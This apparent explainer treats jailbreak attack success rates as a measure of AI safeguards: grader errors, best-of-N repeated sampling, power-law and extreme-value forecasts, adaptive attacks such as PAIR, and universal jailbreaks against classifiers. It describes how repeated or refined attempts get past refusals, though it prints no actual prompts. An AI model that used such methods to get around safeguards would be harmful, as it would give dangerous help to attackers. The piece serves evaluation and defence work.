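# Attack success rates and the single universal jailbreak: measuring safeguards against catastrophic misuse

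## What an attack success rate measures

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, try to stop them from giving harmful help. The companies and outside researchers then attack the models to find where those efforts fail, a practice known as red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. The result can be a list of troubling examples, but it is often a percentage, the attack success rate (ASR). An ASR of 1% means that 1 attack in 100 worked, and a newcomer may reasonably ask whether that makes the model safe.

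An attack success rate of 1% may be tolerable for some harms. It is weak evidence that safeguards are adequate against others, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, because one success may matter more than ninety-nine failures.

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, monitor how people use the models and ban accounts. Many also run classifiers, separate automated systems that screen requests or replies and block those they classify as harmful. A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. The grader, which determines whether a reply counts as a success, may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a classifier or another language model.

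### The fraction and what goes into it

The formula itself is short:

ASR = successful attacks ÷ attacks tried

An attack success rate depends on the requests, the number of attempts the testers allow and the grader. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much each of these can change the rate for the same model.

The researchers reviewed 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of a provider's usage policy forbids. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly permitted. Even without a jailbreak, between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests were counted as successes, depending on the model. Many of these may have been models answering harmless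 questions.

The attack success rate also depends on how many replies researchers sample for each request. Some score one reply, while others count a request as a success if any of several hundred replies complies, which raises the rate even if the model is the same.

The grader's effect can be put in a formula. Let α be the true share of attacks that succeed. Suppose the grader recognises a fraction TPR of the real successes (the true positive rate) and wrongly flags a fraction FPR of the failures (the false positive rate). Then, with one attempt per request, the rate a tester should expect to report is:

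expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rare, most of the reported rate comes from failures wrongly counted as successes. With a true rate of 1%, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures will report about 5.9%, nearly six times the true rate. Grader errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both fail half the time, with a grader that is 80% accurate on each. Because the grader makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

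Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, observed the same thing on real outputs. They took 1,040 replies from two small open models under one type of attack and ran them all through each of eight commonly used graders. A human annotator put the success rate at 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other, which is not a meaningful difference. The automated graders gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of them disagreed about which model was weaker. Some of the spread came from different definitions of success, since some graders count any reply that does not refuse and others count only text that could plausibly cause harm. Some came from errors, such as one grader flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

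### Two founding studies

The practice of reporting red teaming results as a rate comes largely from two 2022 papers, one that used machine-written attacks and one that used attacks written by people.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to supplement hand-written tests, which are expensive and therefore few, with questions written by a language model. The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Gopher also served as the attacker and wrote the questions. A smaller classifier, which the researchers had trained on an existing collection of adversarial conversations, marked each of the chatbot's answers as offensive or not.

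The first batch held half a million small-talk questions, and 3.7% of them (18,444) drew an offensive reply. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for a chosen outcome, to make the question-writer better at provoking the chatbot. In the most aggressive version, the share rose above 40%, but the questions had also grown repetitive, with 78% containing one particular word. Both figures are correct success rates for the same chatbot, which did not change between tests. The lower rate is nearer to what a chatty but well-meaning user might run into, and the higher rate is nearer to what a persistent provocateur gets after finding a weak spot.

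Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, relied on people. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who held open-ended conversations with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. They produced 38,961 attacks. Behind the assistant stood one of twelve models, in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters) and four types:

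- a plain language model;
- a model prompted with sample conversations to be helpful, honest and harmless;
- a "rejection sampling" model, which drafted sixteen replies and kept the least harmful;
- a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that is, rewarded for replies of a kind that people had preferred.

The researchers measured success in two ways. First, workers rated their own attack at the end of each conversation, from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and about 35% of attacks succeeded by these ratings. Second, the researchers used a model to give each reply a harmlessness score, where lower means more harmful, and took the lowest score in each conversation. They trained this model on choices that workers made during conversations, when they saw two candidate replies at every turn and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define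 "harmful" and left that judgement to the workers.

On both measures, rejection sampling made the assistant hardest to attack, though partly because its replies tended to be evasive. On the harmlessness score, the RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. When three reviewers re-read a sample of 1,000 attacks, they and the original attackers agreed only weakly on which had worked. Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.32, and rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to yes or no.

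The 35% is also an average over an uneven sample. Nearly half the attacks (17,739) targeted one model, the largest of the prompted ones, because the researchers needed that data for training. About 50 workers supplied some 80% of all attacks, and a few reused a template to finish more paid tasks. The comparisons between models still held after statistical controls for unusually prolific or skilled workers, so the study's ranking of types of training is more reliable than its overall rate.

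### Harm that adds up and harm that one success can cause

For the failures these teams mostly had in mind, a rate was a sensible thing to measure. The classifier in the first study looked for offensive language. In the second, the commonest aims that reviewers identified were discrimination, hate speech, incitement to violence, unethical conduct such as lying and cheating, and bullying. An insulting reply does limited damage to whoever reads it, so the damage across all users is roughly a product:

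total harm ≈ number of replies × share that are harmful × average harm of each

Halving the share of offensive replies halves the harm. Over a million replies, a chatbot with a rate of 3.7% gives 37,000 offensive ones, and a chatbot with a rate of 0.37% gives 3,700. Most people would agree that the second chatbot is about ten times better.

Even in 2022, some harms did not fit this pattern well. Perez and colleagues also had their chatbot answer 100,000 questions meant to elicit telephone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies contained one. Most of the numbers were invented, but 72 appeared exactly once in the training data, including the mobile numbers of real people. For a person whose number leaks, a single reply may do most of the harm, even if the average is low.

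Help with weapons is the extreme case. Many people who get a fragment of dangerous chemistry out of a chatbot could not use it or would not want to, but one capable user with full and accurate assistance could cause most of the harm the model ever contributes to. A very rare event then dominates the "average harm of each" in the product above, and the number of successes no longer tracks the total harm.

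An ASR also gives every success the same weight, regardless of how the successes are distributed. Suppose testers try 100 jailbreaks on each of 100 weapons questions, and 100 of the 10,000 attacks succeed, for an ASR of 1%. Each jailbreak might have unlocked a different question, so an attacker would have to find and combine all 100 to get every answer. Or one jailbreak might have unlocked all 100 questions while the other 99 failed. The ASR is the same in both cases, but in the second the safeguards have failed for anyone who has that one jailbreak.

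Perez and colleagues warned that "adversaries only need one attack to succeed", whereas defenders must stop them all. In later work on weapons safeguards, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) counts universal jailbreaks and estimates what it costs to find one. A universal jailbreak is a single method that reliably unlocks answers across a range of forbidden requests.

Ganguli and colleagues also doubted that their crowdworkers could tell a working answer from a useless one when an attack asked for bomb-making instructions or a drug synthesis. Unlike recognising an insult, judging whether a weapons protocol would work takes knowledge of the field, so the researchers suggested bringing in specialist organisations to do it.

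### The rate in current benchmarks

Even so, general safety testing still uses the ASR. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 report one. A recent large example is *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from a consortium of companies and universities that maintains shared tests for AI systems. The paper acknowledges that the ASR is sensitive to attack settings and to the grader. It keeps the measure because it is familiar, easy to interpret and comparable with earlier work, and pairs it with a baseline.

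The benchmark tests eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 264 requests, 24 in each of eleven categories of harm. Testers first send each request unchanged, and the share of replies that break the MLCommons safety standard is the baseline rate. They then rewrite the same requests with known jailbreaks and send those. The share of violating replies under attack is the attack success rate (ASR), and the difference between the two rates is called the resilience gap.

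| Category | Baseline rate (%) | Rate under attack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56 | 16.67 | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65 | 17.85 | 14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71 | 21.79 | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31 | 17.67 | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08 | 18.65 | 7.57 |

Hate and weapons have similar ASRs under attack, about 22% and 18%, but the baselines show a difference that the ASRs alone do not. Without a jailbreak, models gave violating replies to many of the hate requests but refused nearly all the weapons requests. The counts behind the baselines are small, however. With 24 requests and eight models, the 3.65% for weapons is 7 replies out of 192. The requests were also not a random sample, since the team picked ones that most models in a trial run handled safely but at least two did not.

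Three of the eight models gave fewer violating replies under attack than without it. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised the jailbreaks or failed to understand the rewritten requests, or that the automated grader may have misread disguised answers. The data are not enough to tell which of these happened.

The grader is the weakest part of the measurement. When checked against human labels, it passed 16.4% of violating replies as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe replies as violating. Those error rates cannot hold across the whole benchmark, because the grader would then report an attack success rate of at least 37.9% even if no model misbehaved, and the overall reported rate under attack was 18.65%. The labelled sample presumably contained a larger share of hard-to-grade replies than the full run. Readers can't calculate the true rates from the published numbers,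 and Maple and colleagues advise against treating those numbers as precise.

The 17.85% for weapons may include replies that approve of a weapon but give no usable instructions. The grader scores each reply on whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and on whether it gives practical help, and a top score on either counts as a violation. The figure is also an average over eight models. MLCommons withholds individual models' results in every category, partly because of the grader's errors. For weapons, it expects to keep publishing only pooled figures, because it weighed each disclosure by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm. That choice is defensible, but the average hides the weakest model's result, and an attacker is free to pick that model. An attacker can also send the same request repeatedly, while the benchmark's figures are based on one reply to each prompt.

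## How repeated attempts raise the chance of a single success

An attacker can repeat a request after a model refuses it. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request 99 times may answer it on the hundredth attempt. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts and with how likely each attempt is to succeed.

### The formula for one request

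Suppose an attacker makes the same request n times. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, an attacker has about a 1% chance of at least one success after 10 attempts and a 9.5% chance after 100. The chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. After 3,000 attempts, it is about 95%. For any small p, the chance of at least one success is about 63% after 1/p attempts and about 95% after 3/p attempts.

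If a developer cuts the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 0.01%, an attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of a success. This helps a great deal if each attempt takes effort or if the provider limits the number of attempts by banning accounts after a few blocked requests, but it helps less if a script makes the attempts. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) automated the process against OpenAI's GPT-4o. A run with up to 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests.

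Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success only if the model's replies vary, since a model that always gave the same reply would refuse the thousandth attempt if it refused the first. When Hughes and colleagues used the models' least random setting, repeating a request 500 times without changing it barely raised the success rate.

### Why an average rate cannot go into the formula

In the formula, p is the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. An attack success rate is usually an average over many requests, and very different sets of p values can have the same average. For an average of 1%, the table shows the share of requests for which at least one attack would succeed after a given number of independent attempts at each.

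| How the 1% average arises | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request yields 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| One request in 10 yields 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% | 10% |
| One request in 100 always yields, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one attempt per request would show a success rate of about 1% whether every attempt has a 1% chance of success or one request in 100 always succeeds and the others never do. In the first case, an attacker who keeps trying can succeed on most requests within 100 attempts each, and on almost all within 1,000. In the second, the attacker gains nothing by retrying.

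For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of requests on which at least one independent attempt succeeds is highest when all requests are equally vulnerable. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit, and the true share may be far lower. This limit applies to the whole set of requests. A particular request can be much more vulnerable than the average, and an attacker with a specific goal cares only about that request.

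Real requests vary widely in how hard they are to jailbreak. Hughes and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Attacks succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts, but on only 78% within 10,000, because the requests that remained after the early successes were far harder. If all 159 had been equally vulnerable, the 41% figure would imply a per-attempt success rate p of about 0.5%, and attacks would have succeeded on 99.5% of the requests within 1,000 attempts.

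The spread of success rates across requests can also change while the average stays the same. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 requests to two of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 models under 49 sampling settings, which control how varied a model's replies are. They drew 49 replies to each request at each setting. The success rate for single replies stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose steadily as replies became more varied.

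This happened because, at the more random settings, more of the nearly immune requests gained a small chance of success, even though the chance fell for many others. Raising a request's chance from 0% to 5% hardly changes the average, but it gives that request a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 49 attempts. A developer who measured only the single-reply rate would have seen almost no change.

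### How the success rate grows with attempts

When researchers allow several attempts at each request, they usually treat the whole series as one attack, which succeeds if any attempt in it succeeds. The result is a best-of-N rate, where N is the number of attempts allowed. Hughes and colleagues measured such rates for text, images and audio, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for the other two. On most models the rates came close to a power law, a relation in which each tenfold increase in one quantity multiplies the other by a fixed factor:

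−log(ASR) = a × n^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data. As n grows, the right-hand side approaches zero and the ASR approaches 100%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rates of 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000 imply a b of about 0.28. If the same curve held, 100,000 attempts would bring the rate to about 88%. These figures describe models from 2024, so the shape of the curve is of more lasting interest than the specific rates.

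With a dependable curve, a developer could predict the result of a much larger attack from a small test. Hughes and colleagues tried this by fitting the power law to the first 1,000 attempts and extending it to the full number. The forecasts missed the final success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were good for models with low final rates but consistently too low for models with high ones. Underestimating the rate is more dangerous than overestimating it for a developer deciding whether a model is safe to release.

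The power law seems odd at first, because the chance that all n attempts at a single request fail is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks exponentially and so falls more steeply than a power law. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data from Hughes and colleagues and confirmed that each request follows the exponential curve, while only the average over requests follows a power law.

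The hardest requests account for the difference. After n attempts, nearly every request with a p well above 1/n has succeeded at least once, so the share that has never succeeded is roughly the share with a p below 1/n. If the share of requests with a p below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero, the share that has never succeeded falls in proportion to n^(−b).

Schaeffer and colleagues show that the average follows a power law with exponent b if the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b − 1). Under mild further assumptions, the converse also holds. When b is below 1, as it is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the density rises as p approaches zero, so a large group of requests has almost no chance of succeeding on any single attempt.

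This also explains why one model in the data, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, was jailbroken faster than any power law would allow. Every request to it succeeded within the attempt limit, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

### Estimating the spread first

If the spread of p across requests determines the curve, a tester can estimate the spread and calculate the curve from it. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, do this in two steps. They make a modest number of attempts at each request and count the successes. They then fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, to the underlying probabilities. Its shape near zero supplies the exponent b, and the forecast for a larger number of attempts N follows from the rate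 measured at n:

predicted ASR at N = 1 − (1 − ASR at n) × (n/N)^b

The same success rate at 100 attempts can lead to quite different rates at 1,000, depending on b. Suppose that after 100 attempts, half the requests have succeeded at least once. If b is 0.4, the share that has never succeeded falls from 50% to about 20% by 1,000 attempts, so the predicted success rate is 80%. If b is 0.1, that share falls only to 40%, and the predicted rate is 60%.

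Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate at 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 1.25 in its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler baseline. Either figure is small enough to be useful. In a simulation, 50 attempts per request estimated the spread nearly as well as 1,000, but the simulated data followed a Beta distribution by design.

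Whether real data follow a power law is disputed. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent rises as attempts accumulate. In his model, the number of very hard requests falls faster than any power of p, so the share of requests not yet jailbroken eventually falls faster than a fixed power law predicts. If he is right, success rates forecast from a small test will tend to be too low, and the error will grow as the forecast extends to more attempts. That could be one reason why Hughes and colleagues underestimated the high final rates, though their data don't settle the matter.

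Biroli also offers an explanation for reports that the power law gives way to an exponential curve at very large numbers of attempts. Because a test set is finite, attacks eventually succeed on all but the hardest few requests. The rest of the curve then depends only on those few, and each one's curve is exponential. The change may therefore result from the size of the test set and reveal little about the model.

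### Forecasting the worst query

The methods so far predict how many requests will succeed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how dangerous the worst query will be when a model has far more users than testers. A test set typically holds hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

For each of 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances, the researchers had a language model write 100,000 differently worded queries asking for the same instructions. Each query has its own elicitation probability, the chance that a reply to it contains the harmful content. This is the p in the earlier formula, for a single wording.

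The researchers use a small sample to predict the largest p among many queries. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as the worst flood in a century. The method has four steps.

1. Measure p for each query in the test and convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads very small probabilities apart.
2. Take the ten highest scores. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that the upper tail has the shape that statisticians call Gumbel, in which log S(ψ) = cψ + d for some constants c and d. Fit the two constants to the ten scores.
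3. Among n queries, expect the highest score to lie near the level that only 1 query in n exceeds. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving gives ψ(n) = −(log n + d)/c. The constant c is negative, so the score rises with n.
4. Convert the score back into a probability: p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

In this scheme, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p(n) by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. In base 10, −log p(n) has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. Extending this trend gives a p of about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000, so a danger too small to notice in the test becomes a practical one at scale.

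The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be, on two Claude models and their base versions. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or roughly a factor of 50, and 72% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4, or a factor of about 250.

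Its errors are at least more often on the cautious side. It underestimated the worst query in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence because that takes little computation, although a real attacker would accept any wording that worked. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole replies and checked them for a keyword that suggested a harmful answer. The forecast of the largest p was off by 0.17 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method correctly predicted whether the largest p would exceed 0.5 in 75% of cases.

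Jones and colleagues also calculate the chance that at least one reply is harmful when every query gets a single try. The formula for one request extends naturally to queries with different probabilities:

chance of at least one harmful reply = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The chance of getting at least one harmful reply across many queries can be high even when no individual query is likely to produce one. A developer who searched only for a query that reliably produces harmful replies could find none and still see harmful replies in deployment.

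### Where the forecasts fail

All these methods extrapolate from attempts of one kind to more attempts of the same kind, so a curve fitted to requests for insults does not justify a forecast about requests involving weapons. Jones and colleagues tested up to about a thousand times as many queries as they had used to fit the curve, and assumed the later queries came from the same source as the earlier ones. Feng and colleagues likewise warn that their fitted values are specific to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one grader.

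Power-law and Beta-distribution curves also assume that every request eventually succeeds, so that the success rate tends to 100%, an assumption testers would rather not make. If the safeguards fully blocked some requests, the true curve would level off below 100%. A test with 1,000 attempts cannot easily distinguish a request with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt from one with no chance, since both will almost certainly show no successes.

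An attacker who learns from failures poses a more serious problem for this calculation. Jones and colleagues consider only non-adaptive attackers, who don't change their queries in response to what the model does, and Biroli excludes attacks that build on earlier attempts. When attempts depend on one another, the constant p is replaced by a sequence of probabilities, where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds given that the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success is still one minus the product of the failure probabilities, but the later probabilities can no longer be inferred from early attempts.

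Suppose an attacker makes 500 attempts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, then notices something useful and makes 500 more, each with a 1% chance. The chance of at least one success is 99.6%. A forecast that assumed the initial 0.1% rate for all 1,000 attempts would have put it at 63%.

Measured results show the effect too, though unevenly. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested three versions of PAIR, an attack that revises its prompt after each reply, on 100 HarmBench requests. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the average success rate over the three versions was 20% after one round and 59% after three. Three independent attempts with a 20% average could have reached at most 49%, and only if every request were equally vulnerable. Against the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the average rose from 31% to 67%, just under the maximum of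 68% for independent attempts. With 100 requests, these figures carry several points of sampling error, but they still suggest that the maximum for independent attempts offers little protection against an attacker who adapts.

### Comparing rates from different numbers of attempts

The success rate depends so heavily on n, the number of attempts, that it is a mistake to compare rates with different values of n. Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a well-known comparison of two attacks on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The original study reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG, and concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective.

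The two rates measured different things. For Generation Exploitation, the testers drew 392 replies to each request and graded only the one that looked most harmful. For GCG, they graded a single reply to each request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 98%, so even a weak attack can score very highly under the first method. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. A fairer test would have drawn 392 replies to each request for GCG as well.

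Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than simply repeating a request. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts at each request. The strongest reached a success rate of 88% on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model without a jailbreak, drew 50 replies to each, and got 83%. The graders were not identical, and many of the requests were harmless, so 83% is not a measure of danger. But if a jailbreak does no better than plain repetition over the same number of attempts, the result is no evidence that the jailbreak adds anything.

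Even when two attacks are given the same number of attempts, which one ranks as stronger can depend on that number. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The attack with the lower success rate at one attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts, so a defender who looked only at single-attempt rates would have misjudged which was the greater threat over repeated attempts.

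In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues produced a sharper reversal by changing how many attempts each of two attacks got and how those attempts were arranged. They tested the attacks on Vicuna, a small open model, using 50 harmful requests. The DeepInception attack went from one reply per request to five. The rewriting attack went from five separate searches, each with up to five rounds, to a single search with up to five rounds.

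| | DeepInception | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Original arrangement | 32% | 64% |
| Revised arrangement, at most five replies each | 66% | 16% |

Under the revised arrangement, a 32-point lead for rewriting became a 50-point lead for DeepInception. This arrangement looks fairer, but it cut both the number of replies and the number of starting points for rewriting, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Rewriting also uses extra model calls to revise its prompts, so equal numbers of replies do not mean equal computation. The DeepInception result agrees with the earlier point about averages. If every attempt had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one of five would have succeeded 85% of the time, well above the 66% measured.

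### Grader errors also accumulate

More attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed and the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly flags a share f of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in n failed attempts is 1 − (1 − f)^n. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, f is 1% and each request gets 50 attempts, so the grader would report success on 39.5% of requests even if the model refused every time. A grader that looks accurate on single replies can therefore be too error-prone to measure a best-of-N rate.

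In one experiment, researchers sent 50 harmful requests, unchanged, to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and collected 100 replies to each. A grader that counted any reply without a common refusal phrase as a success gave a success rate of 100%. A trained classifier gave 80%. Another language model, instructed to check whether a reply was specific and convincing, gave 50%. Some of the supposed successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request.

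One of the researchers also read the replies and, without formal criteria, judged the rate to be about 42%. None of the four figures is a firm measurement, but the lower two suggest that repetition alone drew harmful answers to a good share of requests. In the same study, the model refused all 50 requests when each was sent only once.

Hughes and colleagues dealt with false successes by reading every reply that their automated grader flagged. But their attack stopped as soon as the grader reported a success, so if a reader later rejected that reply, the request counted as a failure even though further attempts might have succeeded. On two models, the curve seemed to flatten for this reason, which wrongly suggested that the attack had reached its limit.

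### Best, mean and union success

Most attacks have settings, so repeated attempts can differ by more than chance. Testers who try several configurations usually publish the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal propose publishing three figures: the success rate of the strongest configuration (the best rate), the average rate over all configurations tested (the mean), and the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded (the union). They tested nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of an attack called bijection learning, each on 100 requests.

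| Attack and model | Best (%) | Mean (%) | Union (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral-7B | 69 | 39.7 | 88 |
| PAIR, Qwen3-0.6B | 75 | 51.6 | 93 |
| Bijection learning, Mistral-7B | 81 | 15.9 | 100 |
| Bijection learning, Qwen3-0.6B | 52 | 7.1 | 85 |
| Bijection learning, Llama-3.1-8B | 17 | 2.7 | 43 |

The mean success rate is what an attacker could expect from a configuration picked at random, and for bijection learning it is far below the best configuration's rate. The researchers express this gap as (best − mean) ÷ best, which is 0 when all configurations work equally well and approaches 1 when only one works. On Mistral-7B, it is 0.42 for PAIR and 0.80 for bijection learning. The union, which is the share of requests that succeed with at least one configuration, matters most to a defender who fears a single success, since an attacker can try every configuration. On Llama-3.1-8B, the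 union was 43 of the 100 requests, while the best single configuration had a success rate of 17%.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that the success rate of an attack's best configuration doesn't fully describe what an attacker can do, because other configurations succeed on some requests where the best one fails. Some attacks have too many configurations to test them all, so they say testers should publish results for whichever ones they ran, which adds little work. Many papers already report success rates for several configurations but don't say which requests each one succeeded on, so readers can't calculate how many requests succeeded under at least one configuration.

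The union gives an attacker 36 tries at each request, one per configuration, while the best rate comes from one configuration used once. The proposal does not resolve this mismatch, which is of the kind that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. Part of the difference between the best rate of 81% and the union's 100% may therefore come from repetition rather than variety. A tester could separate the two by running the best configuration 36 times on each request and comparing the result with the union. Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of requests jailbroken at each number of attempts, so that readers can compare attacks at whatever number they consider realistic.

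An attacker still has to do some searching when a 100% success rate comes from combining the results of many configurations. On Mistral-7B, every request succeeded under at least one configuration, but no single configuration worked for more than 81 of the 100. An attacker who wanted all the answers would have had to find a configuration that worked for each remaining request.

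## What makes a jailbreak universal, and who decides that it worked

An attacker with a universal jailbreak does not have to find a new one for each request. A weapons project involves many requests, since each answer tends to raise further questions. Its stages also depend on one another, so one missing or wrong answer can ruin the rest, and a jailbreak that works for only one request gives the attacker only one piece of the plan.

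Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), the rules of a program that pays outsiders for jailbreaks, distinguishes universal jailbreaks from narrow ones. A universal jailbreak works reliably whatever the request, while a narrow one depends on the details of one question or context.

### Two systems with the same success rate

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that check both requests to Claude and its replies. The company wrote a list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content, which it calls a constitution. It then had Claude generate many example requests and replies from the list, and trained the classifiers on them.

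In an automated test, the researchers generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and sent them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without the classifiers. The classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

For harms that add up, this is roughly a twentyfold improvement. For help with weapons, much depends on how the remaining successes fall. Suppose an attacker needs answers to ten questions, and imagine two systems that both score 4.4%:

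- In a scattered system, every attack has a 4.4% chance of success on every question, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that one attack answers all ten is 0.044^10, or about 3 in 100 trillion.
- In a concentrated system, 4.4% of attacks answer every question and the rest answer none. About one attack in 23 is a universal jailbreak.

The scattered system is less safe than that tiny probability suggests, because an attacker can use a different attack for each question. Each answer takes about 23 attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.044), so k answers take about 23k attempts. In the concentrated system, the attacker can stop searching after the first success, and each further answer takes one attempt.

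| Answers needed | Average attempts, scattered system | Average attempts, concentrated system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 23 |
| 10 | 227 | 32 |
| 100 | 2,273 | 122 |

The gap in failed attempts is even wider. To collect 100 answers, the attacker fails about 2,170 times on the scattered system and about 22 times on the concentrated one. A provider that bans accounts after a few blocked requests therefore has many chances to stop the attacker on the scattered system. On the concentrated system, it can catch the attacker this way only until they find a working method, because none of their later requests are blocked.

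Real systems lie somewhere between these extremes, and we can't tell where from the 4.4% figure, but attacks by people give some indication. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by the same technique, and one team found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Skilled people refine a method as they go, so their successes cluster far more than independent successes would.

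### Where each test sets the bar

"Reliably" and "whatever the request" give no numerical threshold, so each test needs its own rule for what counts as a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has used several, and Timm and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI use another.

| Test | Requests | How many must succeed | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype of Anthropic's classifiers | 10 on CBRN weapons | All 10, with one jailbreak | A detailed answer |
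| Anthropic's public demo, February 2025 | 8 on chemical weapons | All 8, with one jailbreak | Enough detail in common with a reply from a model without safeguards |
| Anthropic's continuing bounty, March 2026 | A confidential set on biological threats | A wide range, with no published number | Anthropic's own judgement, on a sliding scale of detail and accuracy |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard, July 2026 | 72 in each of five domains | At least 75% (54 of 72), with one fixed method | Passing marks on three automated scores |

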